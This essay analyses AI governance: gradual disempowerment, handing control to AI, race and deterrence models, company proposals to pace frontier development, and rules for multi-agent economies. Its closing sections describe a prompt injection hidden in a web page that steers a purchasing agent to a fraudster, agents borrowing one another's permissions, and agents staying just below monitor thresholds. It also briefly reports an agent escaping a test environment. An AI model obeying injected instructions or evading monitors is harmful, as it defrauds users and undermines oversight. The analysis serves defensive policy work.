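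Suppose people control 80% of all spending, and this falls to 8% while the economy grows 20-fold. They can spend twice as much as before, since 8% of 20 is 1.6 and 80% of 1 is 0.8. They can buy much more of the food, medicine or entertainment that AI has made cheap. But nobody can make much more land, so if buyers get land in proportion to what they spend, people end up with a tenth of what they had. Whether relative disempowerment turns into absolute disempowerment therefore depends heavily on land, energy and raw materials, and on whether the law reserves enough of them for people.

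Kulveit and colleagues would count even the version in which people live comfortably as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct most of the world's resources. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might reasonably accept it. But the comfort would be less secure than it looked if it depended on decisions people no longer made.

### People may fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the force that drives history and people as bystanders. These accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In the past, people have argued over new technologies, organised against them and changed how governments used them. People also act on what they expect (a bank can fail because its customers believe it will), so Jedlička expects serious conflict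 over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist.

This is a fair criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which gives little space to organised resistance. It applies less well to the earlier accounts. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be badly directed and that countries which slowed down would fall behind. In one of Critch's versions, people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies. That would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so the governments do nothing. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while people can still strike, vote out a government or live without the systems they want to stop.

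### What the job figures show

Employment data may show whether AI is starting to remove the need for people, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that since late 2022, French firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, but it finds no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, so something other than AI must explain part of the decline.

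If firms hired fewer beginners while total employment changed little, that would fit what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms stop training people for work they expect AI to take over. It would also fit an ordinary slowdown, since firms often find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss staff.

Call centres are a more direct test, because chatbots do much of the same work. Revelio Labs (2026) estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. In the Philippines, the industry has kept growing so far. Its industry association counted about 60,000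 new jobs in call centres and related services in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026).

These figures are relevant only to the second step of the argument, and a fall of about 5% is small. Workers can also lose jobs in one industry without losing political influence. Better evidence would include the share of national income that goes to wages, and two measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose: AI's share of output, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

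### Handing over by choice

Some people would give AI control deliberately. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a leading AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee does not want this, but he sees no other option once superintelligence exists, and he prefers it to extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander is more positive, writing in an essay Teslo quotes that he would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

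Davidson argues that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might govern much better. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough, what democracy would mean after the handover, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover to AI. The estimate deserves caution because Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing the essay it comes from. Williams adds that a handover is extremely unpopular with the public.

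AI companies have begun to distance themselves from the idea of a handover. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, denied in late 2026 that he or the company supports one. Williams does not believe him and cites his writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no better plan. He considers the alternatives he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for instance, wants people to stay in control by using aligned AI to monitor other AI and keep ahead of it. This would require limiting the speed of progress, and Barak does not know how to do that.

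People could lose control without formally handing it over. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz expects people to give AI more and more power voluntarily, even if each system does what its user and developer want. Each step can be sensible. For example, a ministry might let AI draft its budget because the drafts are better, and then let it settle disputes between departments because it understands the budget best.

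In the first year, the ministry could easily take the work back from the AI. Ten years later, the officials who knew how to write a budget have left, and nobody has trained replacements. Other ministries have built their own systems around the AI's decisions. Officials who disagree with the AI can no longer threaten to stop work, because the work does not depend on them. They probably need a second AI to check whether the first is still serving the public.

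A government could preserve its ability to take back work it delegates to AI by making every delegation expire after a few years and paying staff to practise the work. These precautions take time and money, so they would put it at a competitive disadvantage, like the firm that keeps human approval. They would also offer no protection after a complete handover, because an AI with the final say over everything could cancel them.

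## Can rival developers and states avoid a race and agree on limits?

A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions can fall behind rivals that do not, and so can a developer that spends longer on safety. If all the developers slowed down together, none would lose its place. In late 2026, leading AI companies began to openly propose a joint slowdown. Whether it can work depends on what each party would gain by cheating and whether the others would find out in time to respond.

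### How a race makes teams less careful

The standard model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

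Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose the leader's ability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.5, and both know this. Hostility is 0.6. If the leader takes every precaution, the follower can still win by choosing a safety level just below 0.7. Doing so is worth nearly 0.7 to the follower, compared with only 0.4 if the leader wins safely, so the follower chooses the lower safety level.

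The leader expects this and lowers its own safety level to 0.5, where the follower gains nothing by racing. The follower could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, so its expected value from winning would be below 0.2. A win by the leader is worth 0.2 to it (0.5 × 0.4). The leader therefore wins with a 50% chance of disaster. The expected values are 0.5 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower, compared with 1 and 0.4 if both had taken every precaution.

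When teams know one another's abilities, the winner's safety level is the gap between the top two teams divided by their hostility, capped at 1. Narrowing the gap in the example from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster to 83%, while keeping the gap at 0.3 and halving the hostility removes the risk. This complicates the hope that a multipolar world will be safer, because rivals that are nearly level are the most likely to stop one another from taking over but are also under the most pressure to cut corners on safety.

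The table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1. I calculated these figures from the model's equilibrium.

| Teams | Hostility | Teams know nobody's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
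| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility both increase the risk. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking more risks, and one that knows a rival is close behind has to do the same to stay ahead. Knowing everyone's ability can still be safer than knowing only one's own, because a team that is far ahead learns that it can be careful and still win.

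The model has one race with one winner, and safety work always slows a team down. Real developers release one product after another, and customers avoid some unsafe ones, so some safety work brings in enough sales to cover its cost. The model also assumes that teams judge the danger correctly. Developers that underestimate it would race in cases where the model predicts caution.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers and its rivals then copy them. He writes that rivals become much more interested in a practice when recruits who turned them down say it was why they chose Anthropic. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s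 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade-off, because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate.

### Why a state might strike first

States can also use force to stop a rival before it builds superintelligence, an option the race model leaves out. Suppose two countries are dividing resources worth 100. A war now would destroy 40 and give each country even odds of taking the rest, so each would get 30 on average. If they stay at peace, one will have superintelligence in two years and could leave the other with only 10. The country that expects to fall behind does better by fighting now.

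Both countries would prefer a permanent 60–40 split to war, but the stronger one could later break the deal. Sabotage makes the problem worse because it would harm the attacker much less than war, so a government that would never invade a rival might still be willing to wreck its data centre.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two examples from the nuclear age of people considering an attack on a rising rival. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. Fear of a rising rival makes an attack tempting, but governments also have to weigh retaliation and the chance that they have misjudged the threat.

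### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Their argument has five steps.

1. A state that races to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. It could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it does not.
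2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project.
3. They also have the means, from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres.
4. Each state knows this and expects any bid for dominance to fail.
5. No state makes the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, because sabotage is relatively easy. They want states to make this deterrence more stable by telling one another which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside the data centres. They also propose controls to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and investment in each country's own chip production and armed forces.

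If MAIM worked, it would keep the world multipolar, since nobody could complete a takeover. But the threat of sabotage has to be very reliable. Suppose a state would gain 100 from a successful bid for dominance and lose 20 from a failed one. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance of failure is above 83%. If its rivals detect 90% of such projects and disable 90% of those they detect, the bid fails 81% of the time, which is slightly too low to deter it. Nuclear deterrence can work with a less reliable threat because the penalty is much larger. If the state would lose 2,000 from a failed bid, a 5% chance of failure would deter it.

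Detecting a dangerous project may be the hardest part. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run for a dangerous system looks much like one for a commercial product. The crucial advance might also be a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. A state that is falling behind has a reason to call any rival project a bid for dominance, so it could use a threat meant to prevent conflict as an excuse to start one.

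Sabotage may also delay a project without ending it. Developers can keep copies of a model's parameters in several places, and an attack on a data centre does not erase what the researchers know. The victim can then rebuild secretly in better-protected buildings, and perhaps retaliate.

Each additional state able to sabotage a project adds to the chance of a mistaken attack. If each had a 5% chance a year of misreading a harmless project and attacking it, such an attack would happen in about 10% of years with two states and 40% with ten.

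Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, favours a strategy of restraint, assurance and resilience. A government following it might renounce any attempt at a monopoly on superintelligence, let rivals check that it was keeping its word, and protect its own networks and power grid well enough that a rival's lead would matter less. These measures would remove the need to strike first. Restraint and assurance require some trust between rivals, but a country can improve its resilience by itself. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, greater resilience means a shorter defence time, which makes a leader less likely to win.

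### Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

A country with nuclear weapons might survive a rival's superintelligence by threatening to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its adversaries, for example by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberattack, but they can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can subdue its adversaries without their being able to retaliate.

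AI might produce a strategic monopoly by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, by confusing an enemy's commanders with false information, or by greatly improving missile defences. But an attacker would have to find nearly every submarine and launcher. If a country has ten submarines at sea and its enemy has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the enemy finds all ten only about 60% of the time. Even at 99% each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one submarine survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

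Those chances may not be independent. A new type of sensor that could detect submarines throughout the ocean would expose a country's whole fleet at once, and the country might not know that its enemy had the sensor. Deterrence could therefore become less stable well before anyone can defeat it, because a government that fears for its missiles may build more of them or prepare to launch them at the first warning. The best evidence that nuclear deterrence will last is that nobody has yet managed to track every submarine, but AI could speed up research into how to do so.

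### Altman's three endgames

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had discussed with employees three ways the race between developers might end. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese summary of the report by 龙, gives the details.

In the first endgame, developers would stay independent, but an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would enforce safety standards. Altman prefers this option. In 2023, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, he suggested a body that could inspect developers, require audits and track computing power and energy use. The IAEA depends on governments to punish violations, and they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

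The second option is for the main laboratories to merge. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had suggested about ten years earlier that they combine in an institution like CERN, the European particle physics centre. In the race model, going from five teams to two would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%, if hostility stayed at 1 and the teams didn't know one another's abilities. But a merger would also give one organisation's leaders most of the world's AI, which increases the risk that a few people end up in control.

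In the third endgame, one company's AI becomes able to improve itself, and the company uses the resulting wealth to deprive its competitors of computing power. Altman summed this up as melting everyone else's GPUs, the chips that run AI, and called it the "Eliezer plan" after the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He said it was obviously bad and included only for completeness. This endgame would produce a singleton unless a government stepped in.

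An agency or a merger would need companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale. Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which endgame to promote, but could not fall behind its competitors in the meantime. Teams in the race model face the same problem, since each would accept a limit only if it applied to every team.

### The companies' proposals for limits

In September, Amodei (2026) made the first of the autumn's main proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He proposed that every company admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace together, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls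 on chips.

In November he added an outline for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human oversight, and give governments a way to control the overall pace of frontier AI development. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

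Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition could lead to terrible results but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company gains from a rule that freezes everyone's position, which is a reason for someone else to write the rule. This conflict of interest doesn't suggest that a slower pace would be unsafe.

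On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises its two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to allow looser limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each threshold.

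Altman and Brockman argue that the rules have to be shared so that careful companies do not fall behind. In September, when an agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models. Constantin quotes the company as saying this came "at a real competitive cost".

Their post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. It says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. This is too harsh if OpenAI intends the proposal as an opening offer, but the proposed limit has no starting value and can be loosened, so it does not yet rule anything out.

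### Perplexity as a measure

OpenAI wants to measure progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

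Developers can measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A limit on loss could therefore apply before a developer teaches the model to act as an agent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each company commit to staying within common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

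He also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The recent acceleration may be a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the delayed research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, progress should slow again when the backlog runs out. gw does not claim to be certain, and too few models have been released since February to settle the question. It matters for any agreement because a limit that looks several years away at the old rate could be only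 months away at the new one.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good results. Developers can also change the loss figure by altering the training data or the test format. And a limit on loss would encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

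*Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists some of the figures behind the first drawback. The index in the table combines a model's results on many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

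A common limit is also harder to set because OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own private code, so a loss of 0.9 at one company does not mean the same as 0.9 at the other. Only the slopes are comparable. A shared test text would fix this, but it would have to stay secret, because a developer could lower its loss by training on the text.

METR has suggested one possible reason why loss has accelerated while broader capability indexes have not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), models may differ in how much their answers improve when they write more output tokens before finishing. If this hypothesis is right, loss can improve faster or slower than capability.

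Governments have already had similar trouble with rules based on computing power. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when officials drafted the EU's AI Act, so compute was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Developers now also gain a lot from distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, which the rules often leave out. Caputo (2025) warned of this problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, almost two years before the dispute about loss. According to Kaplan, for example, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in President Biden's now-defunct executive order on AI.

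Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well people oversee agents' actions and how a company divides its computing power between uses. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they also give companies more to argue about, since a model could exceed one limit while staying well below the others.

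### What companies and governments have signed

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, so the accord is not limited to systems that exceed human ability. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

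Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord doesn't limit how capable AI systems can become or set a pace for their development. Outside auditors could still help later, because a company that already admits them would find it easier to accept inspections under a stricter agreement.

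OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would support embedded evaluators and set rules for reporting incidents. The companies disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

Countries have agreed on less. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not slow AI development. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. A month later, the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can advise governments and the dialogue can help them understand one another, but neither can inspect a developer or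 halt a training run. In September 2026, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards on frontier AI.

American export controls on chips hold back Chinese developers, and a wider gap lets the leader be more careful. But the controls may also increase hostility, which would make it less careful. In the race model, if controls widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 and raised hostility from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster would stay at 60%. China would also have more reason to fear falling behind for good, and a state with that fear may strike first.

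### What a working agreement would need

An agreement needs a threshold that everyone can measure, a way to verify that parties respect it, and a penalty for crossing it. It must also cover everyone able to cross the threshold. The companies have worked mostly on the threshold. The other three requirements may be harder to meet, and all four become harder as the number of parties grows.

Trade secrets have already limited what an outside evaluator could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers.

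Anthropic has a legitimate reason for this. In the race model, telling rivals exactly where they stand can make them take more risks, and the redacted material might also have sped up their research. An inspector could instead announce only whether a company is above or below a limit, but outsiders would have to trust the inspector. American companies might accept METR's word about one another, but China's government would be unlikely to, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese inspector.

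Hardware is easier to check than software. Large data centres use enormous amounts of power and are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking AI chips through shipping records, inventories and features that report a chip's location. This would show how much computing power a country has but not how it is used. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to recent growth in capability, though compute may still be the most important resource. An inspector could therefore count every chip and still miss a large advance that came from better algorithms.

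The expected penalty for cheating has to exceed the expected gain. In the earlier example, the follower gets 0.4 if both teams take every precaution and nearly 0.7 if it secretly cuts corners and wins. Suppose inspectors catch it with probability *q*, stop it in time, and impose a penalty *P*. The follower will keep to the agreement if *qP* is greater than 0.3(1 − *q*). Even a penalty of 0.4, which would leave it as badly off as a disaster would, works only if inspectors catch it more than 43% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, they would have to catch it more than 75% of the time.

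None of the companies' voluntary commitments includes a penalty of this kind. A bill that Anthropic has circulated in the US Congress would let the Department of Commerce stop the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government would first have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That would probably be too late to enforce a limit meant to stop developers well before the danger point. No court could impose such a penalty on a foreign government, so an agreement between states would have to rely on sanctions, withholding chips or, at the extreme, sabotage.

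The table assumes that each party keeps to an agreement with an independent probability of 95%.

| Parties | Pairs of parties | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 15 | 74% |
| 20 | 190 | 36% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.6% |

With a single inspection agency, each of 20 parties would deal with one inspector instead of watching 19 others, but this alone would not make the parties more likely to comply. Punishing a cheat also gets harder in a large group, because sanctions are expensive and each member would prefer that others paid for them.

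An agreement can start with few parties because only a few companies are at the frontier, but it can last only a limited time unless others join. If the best open-weight developers were four months behind when the leaders stopped at a limit, and kept working, they would reach it in about four months. The leaders would then have to bring them into the agreement or give it up. The accord includes no Chinese developer, although the best open-weight models are Chinese.

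Toner's point that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach also applies to a limit set by agreement. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model up to the limit, and the cost falls fivefold a year. After three years it would cost $8 million, which thousands of companies could afford. The agreement would then need far more inspectors than when it began, unless governments controlled the chips or had used the time to build defences against models at that level.

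Mistakes are hardest to correct with open-weight models. An inspector can order a company to shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded. The rules would therefore have to apply before publication. They would also have to leave some margin below the limit, because anyone with enough computing power could train a published model past it.

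## How could an ecosystem of AI agents be governed?

An agreement between frontier developers could limit what each builds, but it would not settle who pays when agents from several companies cause harm together. Suppose a café's agent has to buy a $12,000 oven. It hires a research agent from a second company to find a supplier, and a payment agent from a third to place the order. A fraudster has hidden instructions for AI systems in a web page that the research agent reads. The research agent recommends a fake supplier, the payment agent sends the money, and the fraudster disappears.

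The research company can blame the developer of its agent's model, because the model obeyed hidden instructions, and the developer can blame the research company for letting the agent read unvetted pages. The payment company can point out that its agent did what the café asked. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists seven possible causes of harm by an agent, including a faulty model, faulty surrounding software, bad input and an attack by another agent. Who is liable may depend on the cause, which may be hard to establish.

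When something goes wrong among many AI agents, often nobody can trace it to the step that caused it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid and colleagues explain that each company may hold only part of the record, or that investigators may have all of it and still be unable to pick out the decisive step. Sometimes there is no decisive step. Suppose an energy supplier cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price to cope, the agents all leave for the next cheapest, and the cycle repeats. Together the agents destabilise the market, although each has found its customer the best price.

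### Who can set the rules

Reid and colleagues compare three settings. In the simplest, a single organisation runs all the agents. It can log every action, name a person who answers for each agent, and make sure shutting down one agent also stops any others it has started. It still has to watch for agents that use each other's permissions. An agent that is not allowed to read salary records can ask one that is, and the second will often comply, because language models tend to treat requests as legitimate. To prevent this, the organisation has to check permissions at every step, not just at the start of a task.

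In the second setting, several organisations accept common rules and use shared infrastructure. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because both countries' regulators follow an international framework. In their example of what can go wrong, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the beginning, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company cannot cancel the deal on its own and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A final check or a cooling-off period could have prevented this.

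The third setting is the open internet, where nobody vouches for the other side. A company can give its agent so few powers that little can go wrong, or it can join others in adopting voluntary standards. Even the tools that agents use there may be written by AI. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute which found that, among tools agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

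The café made its purchase in this third setting. Most proposals for governing agents try to move such transactions into the second, where somebody can set and enforce rules.

### A separate economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* classifies agent markets by whether people design them deliberately and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for an undesigned, highly permeable market, where a crash among agents could spread directly to people's savings and jobs. They would rather build a partly insulated market, where agents might, for example, use their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

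*Distributional AGI Safety* builds on this idea to propose four layers of protection. Tomašev and colleagues intend them partly for a world where general ability first appears in a network of agents, but most of the layers would also be useful in an ordinary market.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Give agents and their owners reasons to behave well | Identities, deposits, charges, circuit breakers |
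| Minimum safety for each agent | Keep unreliable agents out | Certified resistance to attack, an off switch, confinement |
| Monitoring | Catch failures that the rules did not anticipate | Live risk indicators, test attacks, independent human overseers |
| Regulation | Apply authority from outside the market | Liability law, insurance, limits on market power |

Off switches and monitoring are harder to implement than they sound. An off switch has to stop an agent and all the work it has delegated, so the market has to track every subtask. Monitors have to keep some of their thresholds secret, as financial auditors do, because a capable agent could otherwise stay just below them.

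The layers are meant to make up for one another's failures. But the proposal uses AI systems to judge contracts, watch the market and test its defences. If these systems run on the same model as the agents, they may share the agents' blind spots.

### Tying agents to owners

Before entering the market, each agent would get a cryptographic identity that nobody can forge, and a central directory would link that identity to a verified legal owner. If an agent creates other agents, the link would extend to them too.

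Agents could then build reputations. After a successful sale, a marketplace might issue the seller's agent a digitally signed certificate. A future buyer can check the signature and trust the certificate as much as it trusts the marketplace. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let the café's agent prove it can afford an oven without revealing its budget.

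If agents' identities aren't linked to their owners, reputations are easy to fake. One company could create a hundred agents that recommend each other, known as a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, according to Reid and colleagues. If every identity is linked to an owner, a buyer can count a hundred recommendations from one company's agents as one.

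Copying agents raises a further problem because the law assumes that a person's skills and debts stay together. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) simulates three ways to treat a copy of an agent's skills. The copy can be a new independent supplier, it can be extra capacity under licence with no new participant, or the original's economic position can be split between successors that inherit only some of its obligations. The choice matters to the agent's creditors. If copies count as new suppliers, an owner could move a skilled agent's work to a copy and leave the debts with the original. Making the owner responsible for the debts of both would close this loophole, unless the owner is a shell company with no money.

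### When a deposit deters cheating

A deposit makes some money available even if an agent's owner cannot pay. In the four-layer proposal, an agent must place a deposit with a neutral party before taking on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent was malicious or negligent, the deposit goes to the victim or to an insurance pool.

The proposal gives no deposit amounts, but a simple model shows what they depend on. Suppose an agent's owner can gain *G* by cheating, and overseers catch the cheating with probability *q*. An owner who is caught loses the gain, the deposit *D* and future business worth *V*. On average, cheating brings in (1 − *q*)*G* and costs *q*(*D* + *V*), so it is profitable whenever *D* is less than *G*(1 − *q*)/*q* − *V*. The table shows the deposit needed to remove the profit from cheating when *G* is $1,000.

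| Chance of detection | Newcomer with no business to lose | Agent with $6,000 of future business |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $111 | None |
| 50% | $1,000 | None |
| 10% | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| 5% | $19,000 | $13,000 |
| 1% | $99,000 | $93,000 |

Better detection greatly reduces the deposit needed. A good reputation also reduces it, but only while the owner plans to stay in business. An owner about to leave the market has no future sales to lose, so they should pay the same deposit as a newcomer, though others in the market may not know who is about to leave.

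Wrongly condemning honest agents is expensive. Suppose the overseer catches 10% of cheats but also condemns 1% of honest agents. A newcomer's deposit then has to rise from $9,000 to $10,000, because honesty pays less when honest agents can also lose their deposits. An honest agent would lose an average of $100 per job this way, far more than many small jobs are worth.

The deposit also has to stay in place long enough for any harm to come to light. At 5% interest, tying up $9,000 costs about $1.23 for a day and $450 for a year. Deposits therefore work well for a delivery due tomorrow, but poorly for stolen data that a criminal might use much later. They also favour big companies, because a firm with 1,000 such jobs under way at once would need $9 million in deposits.

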